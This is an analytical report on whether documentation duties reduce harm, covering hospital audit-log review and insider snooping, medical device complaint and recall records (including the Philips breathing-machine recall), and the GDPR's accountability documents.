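If each alert took five minutes to check, the day's alerts would take about 835 hours, or the full working day of more than 100 people. Cutting the false alarms would greatly reduce that workload, while catching all 20 improper accesses instead of 18 would barely change it.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
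|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 18 | 64% |

Random checks do even worse. In the same example, a reviewer who checked 1,000 random accesses a day would expect to find an improper one every 50 days.

The numbers above are invented, but hospitals have described the same difficulty in detecting suspicious access. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Minnesota Health Records Access Study* (2013) surveyed 183 clinics and 29 hospitals and held focus groups with their staff. Respondents called random audits inefficient, and the study found frequent false positives in the automated reports. Of all the facilities, 57% said their records system's inability to flag suspicious access was a challenge, and the same share cited competing priorities.

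About 87% of the hospitals and clinics in the survey looked for unauthorised access when patients complained. Only 34% of the hospitals, or about ten, acted on alerts from their records system, though most used other methods such as random audits. And 8% of all facilities said they did not monitor for unauthorised access at all, years after the federal duty to review logs took effect. The survey is old and included only 29 hospitals. Five years later, the hospital in the email trial could flag an offender the same night, so some hospitals have clearly improved their monitoring.

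### Choosing which accesses to check

Rule-based screening looks for features that make access to a record suspicious. Minnesota hospitals and clinics compared the surnames and addresses of staff with those of patients to find relatives. They also monitored the files of public figures, looked for unusually heavy users of the system, and set up daily Google alerts for local news about people who might have become their patients.

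Such rules reflect known motives for improper access. In a survey of 70 US healthcare providers by the software company Veriphyr, which the Minnesota study cites, the most common breaches were snooping on fellow employees (35%) and on friends and relatives (27%). The rules are also easy to explain to the employees they flag. But they can flag legitimate access, because many people who share a surname are unrelated, and a nurse in a small town will often treat neighbours and colleagues. They would also miss someone looking up a former partner who has a different name and address.

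Explanation-based screening software searches the hospital's other data for a reason an employee might have needed to open a patient's file, such as an appointment, a prescription, a referral or a shift on the patient's ward. It flags for review only the accesses for which it finds no reason.

The two methods can work together. If the software finds a reason for 98% of the million daily accesses but for none of the 20 improper ones, about 20,000 accesses remain. If the earlier detector then flags 1% of the proper accesses among them, it would produce about 200 false alerts a day instead of 10,000, while still catching 18 of the 20 improper accesses. About one alert in twelve would be real, and a few people could check them all.

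The data used to explain why someone opened a record can omit a good reason, such as when a doctor covers a colleague's shift without updating the rota. An explanation can also hide misuse. A nurse who is treating a neighbour's broken wrist has good reason to open the file, but not to read the psychiatric notes in it.

The hospital in the email trial used a test of this kind, flagging staff who were outside the patient's care team and had no permission. Jiang and colleagues report that all the flagged accesses proved to be real breaches. A detector with no false alarms would be remarkable, and the researchers may have counted only the alerts that survived a later check. The result also leaves out improper accesses that the system missed.

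Accuracy matters even when the response is only an automatic email. If the detector in the example emailed everyone it flagged, it would send false accusations to thousands of employees a day, and they would soon learn to delete the messages.

Some hospitals use "break the glass" software, which, according to the Minnesota Department of Health, warns users that they lack authorisation before they enter a restricted record. Unlike the email, this warning could prevent a first offence as well as a repeat. But like the other detection tools in the study, the software was expensive and took additional staff time to manage.

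### Two years of theft in an unread log

*Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), describes a fraud case in Florida. The case shows that an audit log can reveal a lot but helps little if nobody reads it.

In 2009, a man who registered emergency patients for a hospital group with 22 locations began selling information to the manager of two chiropractic clinics. He searched the records for people who had been in car accidents. The manager's staff then phoned them to offer chiropractic treatment and lawyers.

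In July 2011 the hospital fired him for something else, opening the record of a doctor who had been shot dead in one of its parking garages. Nobody checked what other records he had opened. The manager then recruited the fired employee's wife, who worked for the same hospital group.

The hospital began to uncover the scheme in August 2011, when one of its nurses complained. A caller had asked for her daughter, recited the details of the daughter's car accident and offered a lawyer. The hospital looked up who had opened the daughter's file, found the wife and another employee, and fired both. It then reviewed the log more thoroughly and referred the case to the FBI.

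An audit log showed that someone using a worker's password had viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients. Others in the same job typically opened about 12,100 records over the same period. He went through screens listing ten patients at a time, spending less than a second on most of them, but spent longer on patients who had been in car accidents.

Proving that he was at the keyboard took more work because staff shared passwords and could log in at several terminals at once. The hospital had to match the log against payroll records to show that he had been on shift each time, and the FBI added bank and telephone records. He pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison. The manager received four years, and his wife received two years' probation.

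CMS says the scheme lasted three years, though the dates in its account run from late 2009 to October 2011, which is closer to two. The man had viewed about 63 times as many patients as his colleagues, so a monthly list of the heaviest users would have put him at the top without any clever software. False alarms are a serious obstacle to catching someone who looks at one file once, but they are much less of an excuse for missing theft on this scale.

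The log was excellent evidence in court, and the convictions may have deterred others. But the log did not protect the more than 12,000 accident victims whose details he had taken by then.

### What the regulator does about unread logs

The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, keeps finding organisations that don't regularly review their audit logs. According to its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, some of the organisations it investigated in 2024 had never reviewed any record of system activity, and others did so only after a breach or only occasionally. At least four of the 12 breach cases that ended in a payment that year involved a failure to review these records.

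In one case, a former contractor of Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants got into its medical records system three times and reached the data of about 34,310 people. The practice had no procedure for regularly reviewing system activity or for ending the access of people who had left. The federal Office for Civil Rights fined it $1.19 million. In another case, intruders used passwords taken from other websites to enter customers' accounts at Warby Parker, an online glasses seller, between September and November 2018. The breach affected nearly 198,000 people, and the office fined the company $1.5 million, partly because it lacked procedures for regularly reviewing system activity.

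In May 2025, HHS announced a settlement with BayCare, a Florida health system, over weaknesses that a "malicious insider" had exploited (HHS, 2025). BayCare agreed to pay $800,000 (Baker Donelson, *Insider Threats Are Just as Dangerous as Ransomware*). A former employee of a doctor's practice still had access to BayCare's records and allegedly used it to view and share a patient's information. According to the National Law Review, this information included images and videos of the patient's records, and HHS accused BayCare of failing to review system activity regularly.

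These cases give hospitals a reason to read their logs, but probably not a strong one. Each began with a breach or a complaint, so a hospital that never reads its logs faces little risk of a penalty until something else goes wrong. The penalties also came slowly. Gulf Coast reported its breach in April 2019 and was fined in September 2024, and Warby Parker's penalty took six years.

The cases also don't show that reading the logs would have prevented the harm. The office found other failures in all three. Gulf Coast, for example, could have stopped its contractor by closing one account. The office also doesn't say how much of each payment was for each failure.

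Snooping on a single patient is even less likely to attract a federal investigation. Organisations reported 74,299 breaches from 2024 that each affected fewer than 500 people. The office opened investigations into only two of them, but into every larger breach.

Audits could check hospitals before a breach happens, and Congress has required HHS to carry them out periodically since 2009. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that the office had audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017, all by reviewing documents remotely, and had tested at most 8 of the 180 requirements in its own audit protocol. None of the eight concerned technical safeguards, which include the duty to log, and the only two administrative duties from the Security Rule were to analyse risks and to manage them. The audits therefore did not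 check whether organisations kept logs or reviewed them.

The follow-up was as limited as the audits. The office found serious problems at more than 70 organisations but opened only three further reviews. It did not require the others to fix anything. By June 2024 it had begun no new audits, which it blamed on a lack of money.

The inspector general recommended that the office make sure organisations correct the faults its audits find. The office refused, arguing that the audits were voluntary and meant to help, that organisations might stop taking part, and that the law lets them pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a correction plan. The inspector general replied that paying a penalty does not release anyone from the rules. Of the four recommendations, this is the only one that the HHS Office of Inspector General lists as closed without implementation, on 15 July 2026.

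The office has since resumed its audits. According to HHS, by the end of 2024 the office had begun a round that would cover 50 organisations and test the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware.

### Snooping compared with hacking

Concentrating on hacking is easy to defend. The HHS Office for Civil Rights sorts the 2024 breaches by cause, and how the two main causes compare depends heavily on whether one counts incidents or people affected.

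| Breaches in 2024 | Reports, 500 or more people | People affected | Reports, fewer than 500 people | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or other IT incident | 534 | 241.6 million | 885 | 76,693 |
| Unauthorised access or disclosure | 108 | 1.3 million | 69,773 | 196,567 |
| All causes | 663 | 242.9 million | 74,299 | 340,618 |

Unauthorised access or disclosure accounted for 93% of all reports but only 0.6% of the people affected. Hacking accounted for more than 99% of the people affected, including about 192 million in one ransomware attack on a company that processes health data. Without that attack, hacking would still account for about 97% of the people affected by the larger breaches.

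Deliberate snooping is only part of that 0.6%. The category also includes letters and faxes sent to the wrong patient, and in its largest case, a contractor accidentally posted the data of 483,126 people on its website. If hospitals had stopped every snooping employee they reported that year, the total number of people affected would hardly have changed.

Counting the people affected understates the problem of snooping for two reasons. Staff notice ransomware when their files lock, but snooping leaves only a line in a log, so a hospital that doesn't read its logs has few cases to report. The harm from snooping can also be more personal. A patient whose neighbour works at the clinic's front desk and spreads the news of her pregnancy may suffer more than someone whose insurance number was stolen along with millions of others.

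Reviewing logs can also help against hackers, because staff who know what normal activity looks like are more likely to notice an intruder. But a log can at best show that someone has got in. The office found that attackers often got in with stolen or weak passwords. A second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, can keep them out, but the office found that many organisations added one only after a breach.

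In January 2025, HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule. It would tighten the requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication, require vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year, and end the distinction between required and addressable measures. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, report that the government has pushed back its target date from May 2026 and now classes the rule as a "long-term action". For audit logs, the most useful change may be that organisations would have to audit their own compliance at least once every 12 months, including whether anyone had been reading the logs.

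## Have medical device records reduced harm from faulty devices?

US law requires medical device makers to investigate complaints and report serious cases to the FDA, so they have less room to ignore their records than hospitals, which can leave audit logs unread for years. These requirements have helped companies and regulators trace faults, but no published study appears to isolate their effect on harm to patients, and nobody knows how many injuries they have prevented. In the best-documented case, Philips's files contained evidence of a dangerous fault for years before the company recalled millions of breathing machines.

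A study of whether design records reduce harm from faulty devices would be hard to do. Most devices exempt from design records are low-risk, so they would make a poor comparison group for pacemakers or ventilators. Recall counts are also an ambiguous measure of safety, since better records could lead to more recalls even as injuries fall.

### From the design file to the recall

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The company releases a software update to make the pump start up faster. The update has a fault that sometimes makes the pump resume at the previous patient's rate after a nurse changes the battery.

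The design file should show who approved the update and how the company tested it. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), manufacturers must record design changes made after they approve the initial design requirements, including corrections made after release to production. If the testers timed the start-up but never changed a battery, the pump would still be dangerous even though the file was complete.

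The FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software. In 192 of the 242 (79%), the defect came from a change made after the software's first production and distribution. This is a good reason to keep records of changes, but it does not show that the records prevent faulty changes.

An earlier study, which the FDA cited when it introduced design controls, found that design errors caused more than 90% of software-related device failures between 1983 and 1991. The manufacturer had usually not validated the software before routine production. Comparing the two studies' percentages can't show whether software improved, because the studies classified causes differently. For example, a badly tested update is both a design error and a later change.

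The complaint file begins when a nurse notices the wrong rate and the hospital phones the manufacturer. If the manufacturer decides not to investigate, it must record why, and if it can't get the information it needs, it must document its attempts. The manufacturer can miss the fault if the nurse corrects the rate and tells nobody, or if the person taking the call blames user error. It can also miss the fault if different offices describe it in different words, so the FDA expects each manufacturer to make one group responsible for coordinating complaints and does not accept a system that lets staff categorise them inconsistently.

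An **adverse event report** is a notice to the FDA that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The pump's fault could therefore be reportable even if the nurse caught it in time. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers normally have 30 days to report. A five-day deadline generally applies only when the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The manufacturer may miss the deadline or decide the malfunction was too minor to report.

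The corrective action file records how the manufacturer looked for the cause, what it did to fix the problem, and how it checked that the fix worked. The pump's engineers might reproduce the fault, trace it to the update and write a new version. But they might also examine only one model when three others run the same code, or close the file without checking the repair. The new version could also introduce another fault.

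A recall is usually voluntary. The company corrects the devices or removes them from use, and the FDA classifies the recall by its seriousness. Class I, the most serious, means a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious health consequences or death. A company must tell the FDA in writing when it corrects devices in the field to reduce a health risk. If it treats the correction as routine maintenance, the FDA and most of the affected hospitals may not find out about the fault.

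### The Philips breathing machines

In June 2021, Philips Respironics recalled ventilators and machines that treat sleep apnoea by blowing air through a mask. The foam that reduced their noise could break down, and patients could then inhale or swallow black particles or inhale harmful chemicals. The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide, according to the FDA (2024).

From August to November 2021, an FDA investigator reviewed Philips's records at its plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania. The inspection report (FDA, 2021) describes what the company knew and did. It contains the investigator's observations, not a final ruling that Philips broke the law.

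| Date | Evidence in the company's records | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2015 | Emails about crumbling foam; another Philips company had begun replacing the affected part in ventilators | No documented investigation |
| August 2016 | The foam supplier confirmed the problem, and a test found that this type of foam resisted heat and humidity badly | No risk analysis |
| April to June 2018 | 17 complaints about foam in ventilators | A preliminary file, closed after ten weeks, and a new maintenance procedure |
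| June 2019 | Complaints about ventilators and sleep apnoea machines | A formal corrective action file |
| January 2020 | Senior managers discussed the foam at a management review | No further corrective action until April 2021 |
| December 2020 | The company's own assessment found a "significant biological risk" | Recall six months later |

The relevant complaints were hard to find partly because Philips had received so many. When the investigator searched complaints since 2008 for words such as "foam", "debris" and "black", more than 222,000 matched, though many of these may have had nothing to do with the foam. Philips later confirmed 1,254 foam complaints from 2014 to April 2021, only 110 of which had arrived by the end of 2017.

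By 2018, however, staff had found 17 relevant complaints and opened a file on them, so volume does not explain what happened that year. They looked only at two ventilator models, although the company's sleep apnoea machines contained similar foam and had drawn about 80 complaints in the previous four years. They rated harm as unlikely, partly because they thought a patient's airways would filter out the particles. That reasoning assumed healthy lungs, but the patients needed ventilators to breathe. It also relied on a humidifier or bacterial filter that the ventilators could run without.

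The company then told technicians to replace the foam parts at set intervals. It did not check whether this worked or report the correction to the FDA. According to an internal email from August 2018, testing had confirmed that the foam broke down in hot, humid conditions, and the company had decided to keep using it in those ventilators.

Philips's later searches missed evidence it had already collected. In February 2021 it searched the FDA's public database of adverse event reports and found three about foam in its Trilogy ventilators, although at least 14 of the 17 complaints in its own 2018 file had such reports. Its complaint analysis two months later left out seven of the 17.

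The FDA therefore had some warning, though much less than the company. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *With Every Breath*, which analysed tens of thousands of reports, found that Philips had withheld more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years. ProPublica's *How the FDA Failed to Protect Millions of People* also faults the FDA for accepting reports that were years late without, at that point, imposing a penalty. The FDA let Philips revise the dates on which it had first received the complaints, and kept the original dates from the public.

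It is still unclear how much harm an earlier recall would have prevented. According to ProPublica's *After Recall, Philips Must Launch New Safeguards in DOJ Agreement*, the FDA received 561 reports of deaths, but a report does not establish that the foam caused a death. Patient safety advocates expect that assessing the effects will take years.

In April 2024 a federal court entered a consent decree restricting production and sales at several Philips plants until the company meets certain requirements. Repairs have been slow, and some introduced new faults. According to the FDA, some reworked sleep apnoea machines received incorrect or duplicate serial numbers during programming, which could make them deliver the wrong prescription or no therapy at all. In some reworked ventilators, the replacement foam could come loose and block the air inlet. In April 2026 Philips' *Voluntary Recall Information*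 (2026) described work on the sleep apnoea machines as almost complete and work on the ventilators as still under way.

### A faster recall at the same company

Philips dealt with another foam problem much faster. In spring 2021 its supplier sent the wrong foam for a newer ventilator, the Trilogy Evo. The FDA investigator found that the suspect lot reached the production line on 15 April. Philips raised a corrective action request with the supplier on 28 June, and some ventilators failed tests for chemical emissions. The company approved a recall on 15 September, five months after the lot reached the production line. The main recall came more than five years after the first emails about crumbling foam.

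Records probably helped contain the damage. Philips could identify the suspect lot and when it entered production, and the recall covered only certain serial numbers shipped between 15 April and 24 May.

This comparison overstates the value of the records, though. A single bad lot is easier to trace than a material used across many models for years. Philips also had strong reasons to hurry, since it had just announced the larger recall and an FDA investigator was on site from late August. And its paperwork had not kept the wrong foam out. The investigator found no document or agreement that clearly set out the quality requirements for the foam supplier, and the company's monitoring of that supplier had recorded no concerns.

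### Late and missing reports

Other manufacturers besides Philips also reported late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined more than 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

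According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% of adverse event reports arrived within the 30-day limit, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports includes those with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were late by the manufacturers' own dates.

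The late reports included 1,004 deaths and about 198,000 injuries. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for high-risk devices, compared with 6.9% for low-risk ones. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the FDA could address much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. The researchers recommend more active enforcement, according to MedTech Dive.

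The true delays may be longer, since manufacturers supply the dates and may revise them, as the Philips case shows. But the study could not identify any harm caused by late reporting.

Even prompt reports depend on someone recognising that a device may have been at fault. An editorial published with the study argued for active surveillance, in which researchers look for problems in data from routine medical care. This could also measure harm without depending on how diligently manufacturers report.

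### Inspectors and later recalls

Medical device inspections involve a great deal of reading, but their findings reflect more than paperwork errors. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, followed the industry over seven years and found that the outcome of a plant's inspection reliably predicted later recalls. However, the study does not show that inspections prevent faults, because a badly run plant could both fail its inspections and make faulty devices.

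The prediction became less reliable when the same investigator returned to a plant. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the recall hazard, roughly the chance of a recall at any given time, was 21% higher when an investigator inspected a company for the second time and 57% higher after a third inspection. The researchers worry that familiarity weakens inspections. However, these visits were not randomly assigned, unlike the workplace inspections in California, and the FDA may send the same people back to plants with known problems, which would have more recalls anyway. If familiarity is the cause, rotating investigators would be a cheap way to make better use of records that companies already keep.

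### What changed in February 2026

The FDA's new Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It replaces much of the old text with the international standard ISO 13485, which many other regulators already use. The FDA considers the old and new requirements "substantially similar", so most of the files remain under other names. For example, according to Greenlight Guru's *QMSR Resource Hub*, the design history file becomes the design and development file, and device history records become batch records.

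Some of the FDA's changes to its proposal reduced paperwork. It had planned to require a signature from everyone who approved a record, but dropped this after manufacturers objected that it went beyond both the old rule and the standard. It kept its specific requirements for complaint records, partly to ensure the records contain the information needed for adverse event reports.

The new text also drops the old regulation's explicit requirement that every design review include someone not directly responsible for the stage under review. The standard calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, which the FDA considers sufficient. In the pump example, such a reviewer might have asked what happened after a battery change.

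The biggest change is that FDA investigators may see more records during a routine inspection. Companies must audit their own quality systems, audit suppliers, and hold management reviews, in which senior managers consider how well the system is working. Under the old regulation, investigators could not read the reports of these audits and reviews during a routine inspection, though Chapman notes that FDA policy allowed access in some circumstances. They could already see much of the underlying evidence, including complaints and any corrective action that followed an audit.

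FDA inspectors may now read audit and management review reports too, along with quality records made before the regulation took effect. But Keisha Thomas, an FDA official, said at a conference in May 2026 that the agency intends to ask for audit and management review files only when it has a reason, such as finding violations in how a company manages risk (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). By then the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rule. The most common findings concerned risk management, followed by outsourcing and complaint handling.

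Manufacturers had asked the FDA to keep the old protection for audit reports. Some argued that the reports would otherwise become less complete and useful, because employees who expect a regulator to read a report have a reason to leave things out. The FDA replied that other countries' regulators already have access to these reports, that companies have them on file anyway, and that it expects companies to run robust audits as part of a culture of quality.

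Much of this reply is about the burden on companies, but its point about foreign regulators is also relevant to candour. A manufacturer that sells abroad already writes its audits knowing that outsiders may read them, so giving American regulators access may change little. This argument doesn't apply to companies that sell only in the United States.

Suppose a company's auditors find 100 faults and write down 80 of them when their reports are confidential, and managers fix half of those, or 40. If the auditors write down only 60 once the FDA can read the reports, managers must fix two-thirds of them to fix the same number. FDA access therefore reduces harm only if the added pressure to act outweighs the loss of candour, and nobody has yet measured either effect.

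The early signs are mixed. A Johnson & Johnson lawyer told the May conference that the company was training staff about the change and being "more careful" with the wording of internal audits, so that they present the context accurately. This could make the reports clearer or blander. Another lawyer on the panel said clients had not yet raised concerns about candour, but thought it was too early to judge.

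The Philips case partly supports the FDA's position. Senior managers discussed the foam at every management review from January 2020, but took no further corrective action for more than a year. The investigator established this in 2021, after the recall and under the old regulation. An inspector who read those reviews in 2020 could have asked why managers had done so little, although the FDA would first have needed a reason to request them.

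### Do these records suit AI devices?

By August 2024 the FDA had authorised about 950 devices that use AI, many of them programs that analyse medical images. Adverse event reports are a poor guide to how safe these devices are. Babic and colleagues linked 823 such devices to only 943 reports between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for almost two-thirds of the reports. Those two may have more users, or their manufacturers may report more conscientiously, so they aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

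The FDA also received few reports about software sold as a device in its own right, with or without AI. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 such reports from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices.

The reports that do exist often lack basic facts, and those on AI devices are less complete than the rest.

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
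|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

These gaps matter more for AI than for most hardware, because a program that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps. The maker of the glucose monitor recorded that one user refused to help with troubleshooting and another never replied.

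The categories can also be misleading. Two of the 943 reports were classified as deaths, but the text of each either described the death as unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved.

More complete forms would still miss some of the most important faults. Suppose a program detects 90% of strokes on brain scans, but only 80% after a hospital begins treating a different mix of patients. Among 1,000 patients with strokes, the program now misses 200 instead of 100. Because it always missed some strokes, no single missed case shows that it has got worse. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's definition of a malfunction does not fit such gradual declines, or a program that performs worse for one racial group than for others. To detect these problems, someone has to compare the program's results with confirmed diagnoses across many patients. Incident reports under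 the EU AI Act could miss them too.

Recalls of AI devices point to the same weakness in the reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching entry in either the FDA's database or a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. They may have missed some matches because they searched by manufacturer and device name, but many of these faults were probably discovered in another way, such as through the company's own testing.

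Devices that appeared in the databases were recalled more often. Companies recalled eight of the 16 that appeared in both, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. This doesn't prove that the reports gave early warning, because the study counted reports that arrived after a recall as well as those that arrived before it.

What a company knew about a device before selling it may also matter. Companies recalled 7.8% of the AI devices that had no clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those that had one. The evidence was weaker after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. They estimated a 39% higher recall hazard for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but the plausible range ran from a 16% reduction to more than a threefold increase.

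## Has the GDPR's duty to document changed how personal data are handled?

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and required organisations in Europe to describe in writing what they do with personal data. European companies then stored less data and, for a few months, shared it with fewer outside firms. Researchers can't tell how much of this change the documentation duties caused, because they began on the same day as new rights, tighter consent rules and much larger fines. People who write the documents for a living find some of them useful and others close to worthless. The documents have made the clearest difference in individual cases, when a missing or careless risk assessment gave a regulator grounds to intervene.

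### Complying, and being able to prove it

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out principles for handling personal data, including that an organisation must have a legal basis, collect only what its purpose requires, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. Under Article 5(2), the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must comply with these principles and be able to prove it. Article 24 requires the controller to take suitable measures to do both and to keep those measures up to date. A shop that deletes old customer files on time but can't show that it did may therefore be in breach of the GDPR, even though no customer has been harmed.

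Most of the proof comes from three kinds of compliance document:

- The record of processing (Article 30) is the organisation's register of its data use.
- An impact assessment (Article 35) analyses a planned use of data that is likely to put people at high risk. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk would remain, the controller has to consult the regulator before starting. It does not have to publish the assessment.
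- A processor contract (Article 28) binds an outside company that handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud host. Among other things, it must limit that company to documented instructions and allow the controller to audit it.

A controller that neglects these documents risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the principles themselves is twice as high.

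### A register entry for a chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer adds a chatbot to its website to answer questions about orders. Another company supplies the language model. The retailer's entry in its record of processing might look like this:

| Article 30 item | The retailer's entry | What an investigator still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Company name, address, data protection officer's email | Who can switch the chatbot off |
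| Purpose | Answering questions about orders and returns | What else customers ask, and how the chatbot replies |
| People and data | Customers; names, addresses, order numbers, messages | How often customers type in health details or card numbers |
| Recipients | Model supplier, cloud host | What text each of them received |
| Transfers outside the EU | United States, under standard contract clauses | Which conversations went there |
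| Deletion | 90 days after the conversation | Whether the deletion ran |
| Security | Encryption, individual log-ins, limited access | Whether the chatbot can open another customer's order |

Suppose a customer asks where her sofa is and the chatbot replies with a stranger's name and address. The chatbot's entry in the register would be the same before and after the mistake. It would also stay the same if the supplier replaced the model with one that made such mistakes more often, or if an engineer copied six months of conversations into a test database and forgot about them. In the last case, the entry on deletion would be false, but no one could tell from the register.

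Article 30 does not require the retailer to record its legal basis for using the data, although the use is unlawful without one. Many organisations add a column for it anyway.

An impact assessment should deal more directly with the chatbot's behaviour. In a good one, the people writing it would consider what happens if the chatbot retrieves the wrong order, which would lead to a test for that before launch. But the assessment is a forecast, and its quality depends on whether they think of the right failure. To find out what the chatbot told the customer, the retailer would need an event log of the conversations, which would itself be a new store of personal data to protect.

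### What privacy professionals think of the documents

Data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint to oversee compliance, probably read more of these documents than anyone else. In July 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign and litigation group, asked them and other privacy professionals which parts of the law take the most work and which protect people best. It published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation*.

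Respondents thought that impact assessments take a lot of work and give people limited protection, and 82% of those working at controllers said that risk assessments reach a predefined outcome. noyb concludes that the assessments serve to legitimise what the controller already wants to do.

The answer also allows a milder reading. Companies rarely assess a project they don't want, so they usually approve it, but the team may have dropped a data field or shortened a storage period during the assessment. A question about outcomes would not capture such changes. Comparing project designs before and after assessment would reveal them and be a much better test than a survey.

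Respondents also criticized processor contracts, which 80.4% called hardly enforceable "paper compliance". The main reason seems to be that controllers often lack bargaining power. The law assumes that the controller instructs the processor, but 85% agreed that the processor is often the dominant party. A furniture shop, for example, cannot rewrite Amazon's or Microsoft's terms. The European Commission's standard contracts had not solved the underlying problem, according to 69.9% of respondents, and 84.7% thought enforcement would become more likely if the law placed these duties on processors directly, without a contract.

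Respondents were split on records of processing but leaned in favour of them, even though the records take a lot of work. They were slightly against reducing the documentation duties of smaller controllers. They also gave a very high rating to the duty to inform people about the use of their data, which produces privacy notices for readers outside the company. This suggests that they don't dismiss documents in general.

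The sample is weak. noyb recruited through its own social media accounts and a newsletter with more than 13,000 business subscribers, so the respondents had chosen to follow a privacy campaign group. It received 1,190 replies and analysed 510, excluding people who had answered less than three-quarters of the questions or whose companies were not subject to the GDPR. Most respondents worked at organisations with 500 or more employees, whereas most controllers are small. Their estimates of the time spent on each duty also implied impossible working hours, so the estimates are useful mainly for ranking the tasks.

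The survey's main limitation is that it measures opinion. Even unanimous praise for the register would not show that companies lost or misused less data. The criticism deserves somewhat more weight than the praise, because people who write assessments as part of their job have little reason to call them pointless. However, noyb's followers may think worse of companies than their colleagues do.

### Measured effects of the GDPR

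*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 125 academic works on EU data protection law published between 1995 and March 2022. The evidence in them was mainly self-reported or publicly available data. For example, surveys from around the time the GDPR took effect found that more people had heard of it, and some found that people worried less about their privacy. But a survey of more than 26,000 European internet users found that knowing more about data protection law did not reduce their concern.

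Many of the studies of companies examined their documents. Two researchers compared large collections of privacy policies from before and after the GDPR and found clear improvement, though the policies were still terse or vague about people's rights and about sharing data with the police. Another team read the data processing agreements of 13 cloud providers and found that all had updated their terms to fit the new law. But a study of 31 apps that handle health data from wearable devices found that the policies advertised compliance while staying vague about what the companies used the data for. These findings show only what companies wrote, and companies may have improved their policies without changing how they process data.

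Official evaluations have had the same weakness. Li and colleagues point out that the European Commission declared the law an overall success after two years based on a survey of public awareness and counts of regulators' actions.

Economists have since measured behaviour more directly. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a 2024 working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. It found that EU firms responded to the law by cutting the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to similar US firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect, but the drop had disappeared by the end of 2018. *The Effect of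 Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, by Aridor, Che and Salz, found that a company collecting data from travel websites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers because some people used the new option to refuse tracking.

The last of these effects plainly comes from consent. Documentation may have contributed to the other two. A company that has to list its databases may find some that it doesn't need, and one that has to sign a contract with every vendor has a reason to use fewer of them. But a company might equally have deleted data because it feared a fine, or dropped vendors while its lawyers worked out what the law meant. The vendors quickly returned even though the duty to sign contracts remained, which is evidence against the contracts as an explanation.

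Nobody seems to have tested the effects of registers or impact assessments on their own. The GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping a register of their data processing, but only for processing that is occasional, unlikely to put anyone at risk and free of sensitive data. A company that pays its staff every month processes their data regularly, so most employers above and below the threshold have to keep a register, and comparing the two groups would reveal little about what registers do.

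### Is the register a safeguard or only a list?

Some lawyers argue that accountability adds little of its own, because the rules on legal basis, purpose, deletion and security protect people, and the documents only help somebody check that those rules are followed. On this view, unlawful processing harms people even when it is fully documented, and a company that processes data lawfully harms nobody by failing to keep a register. Europe's data protection authorities took a similar view in 2010, when they proposed writing accountability into the law. They presented it as a way to make the existing principles effective and did not claim that it created new ones.

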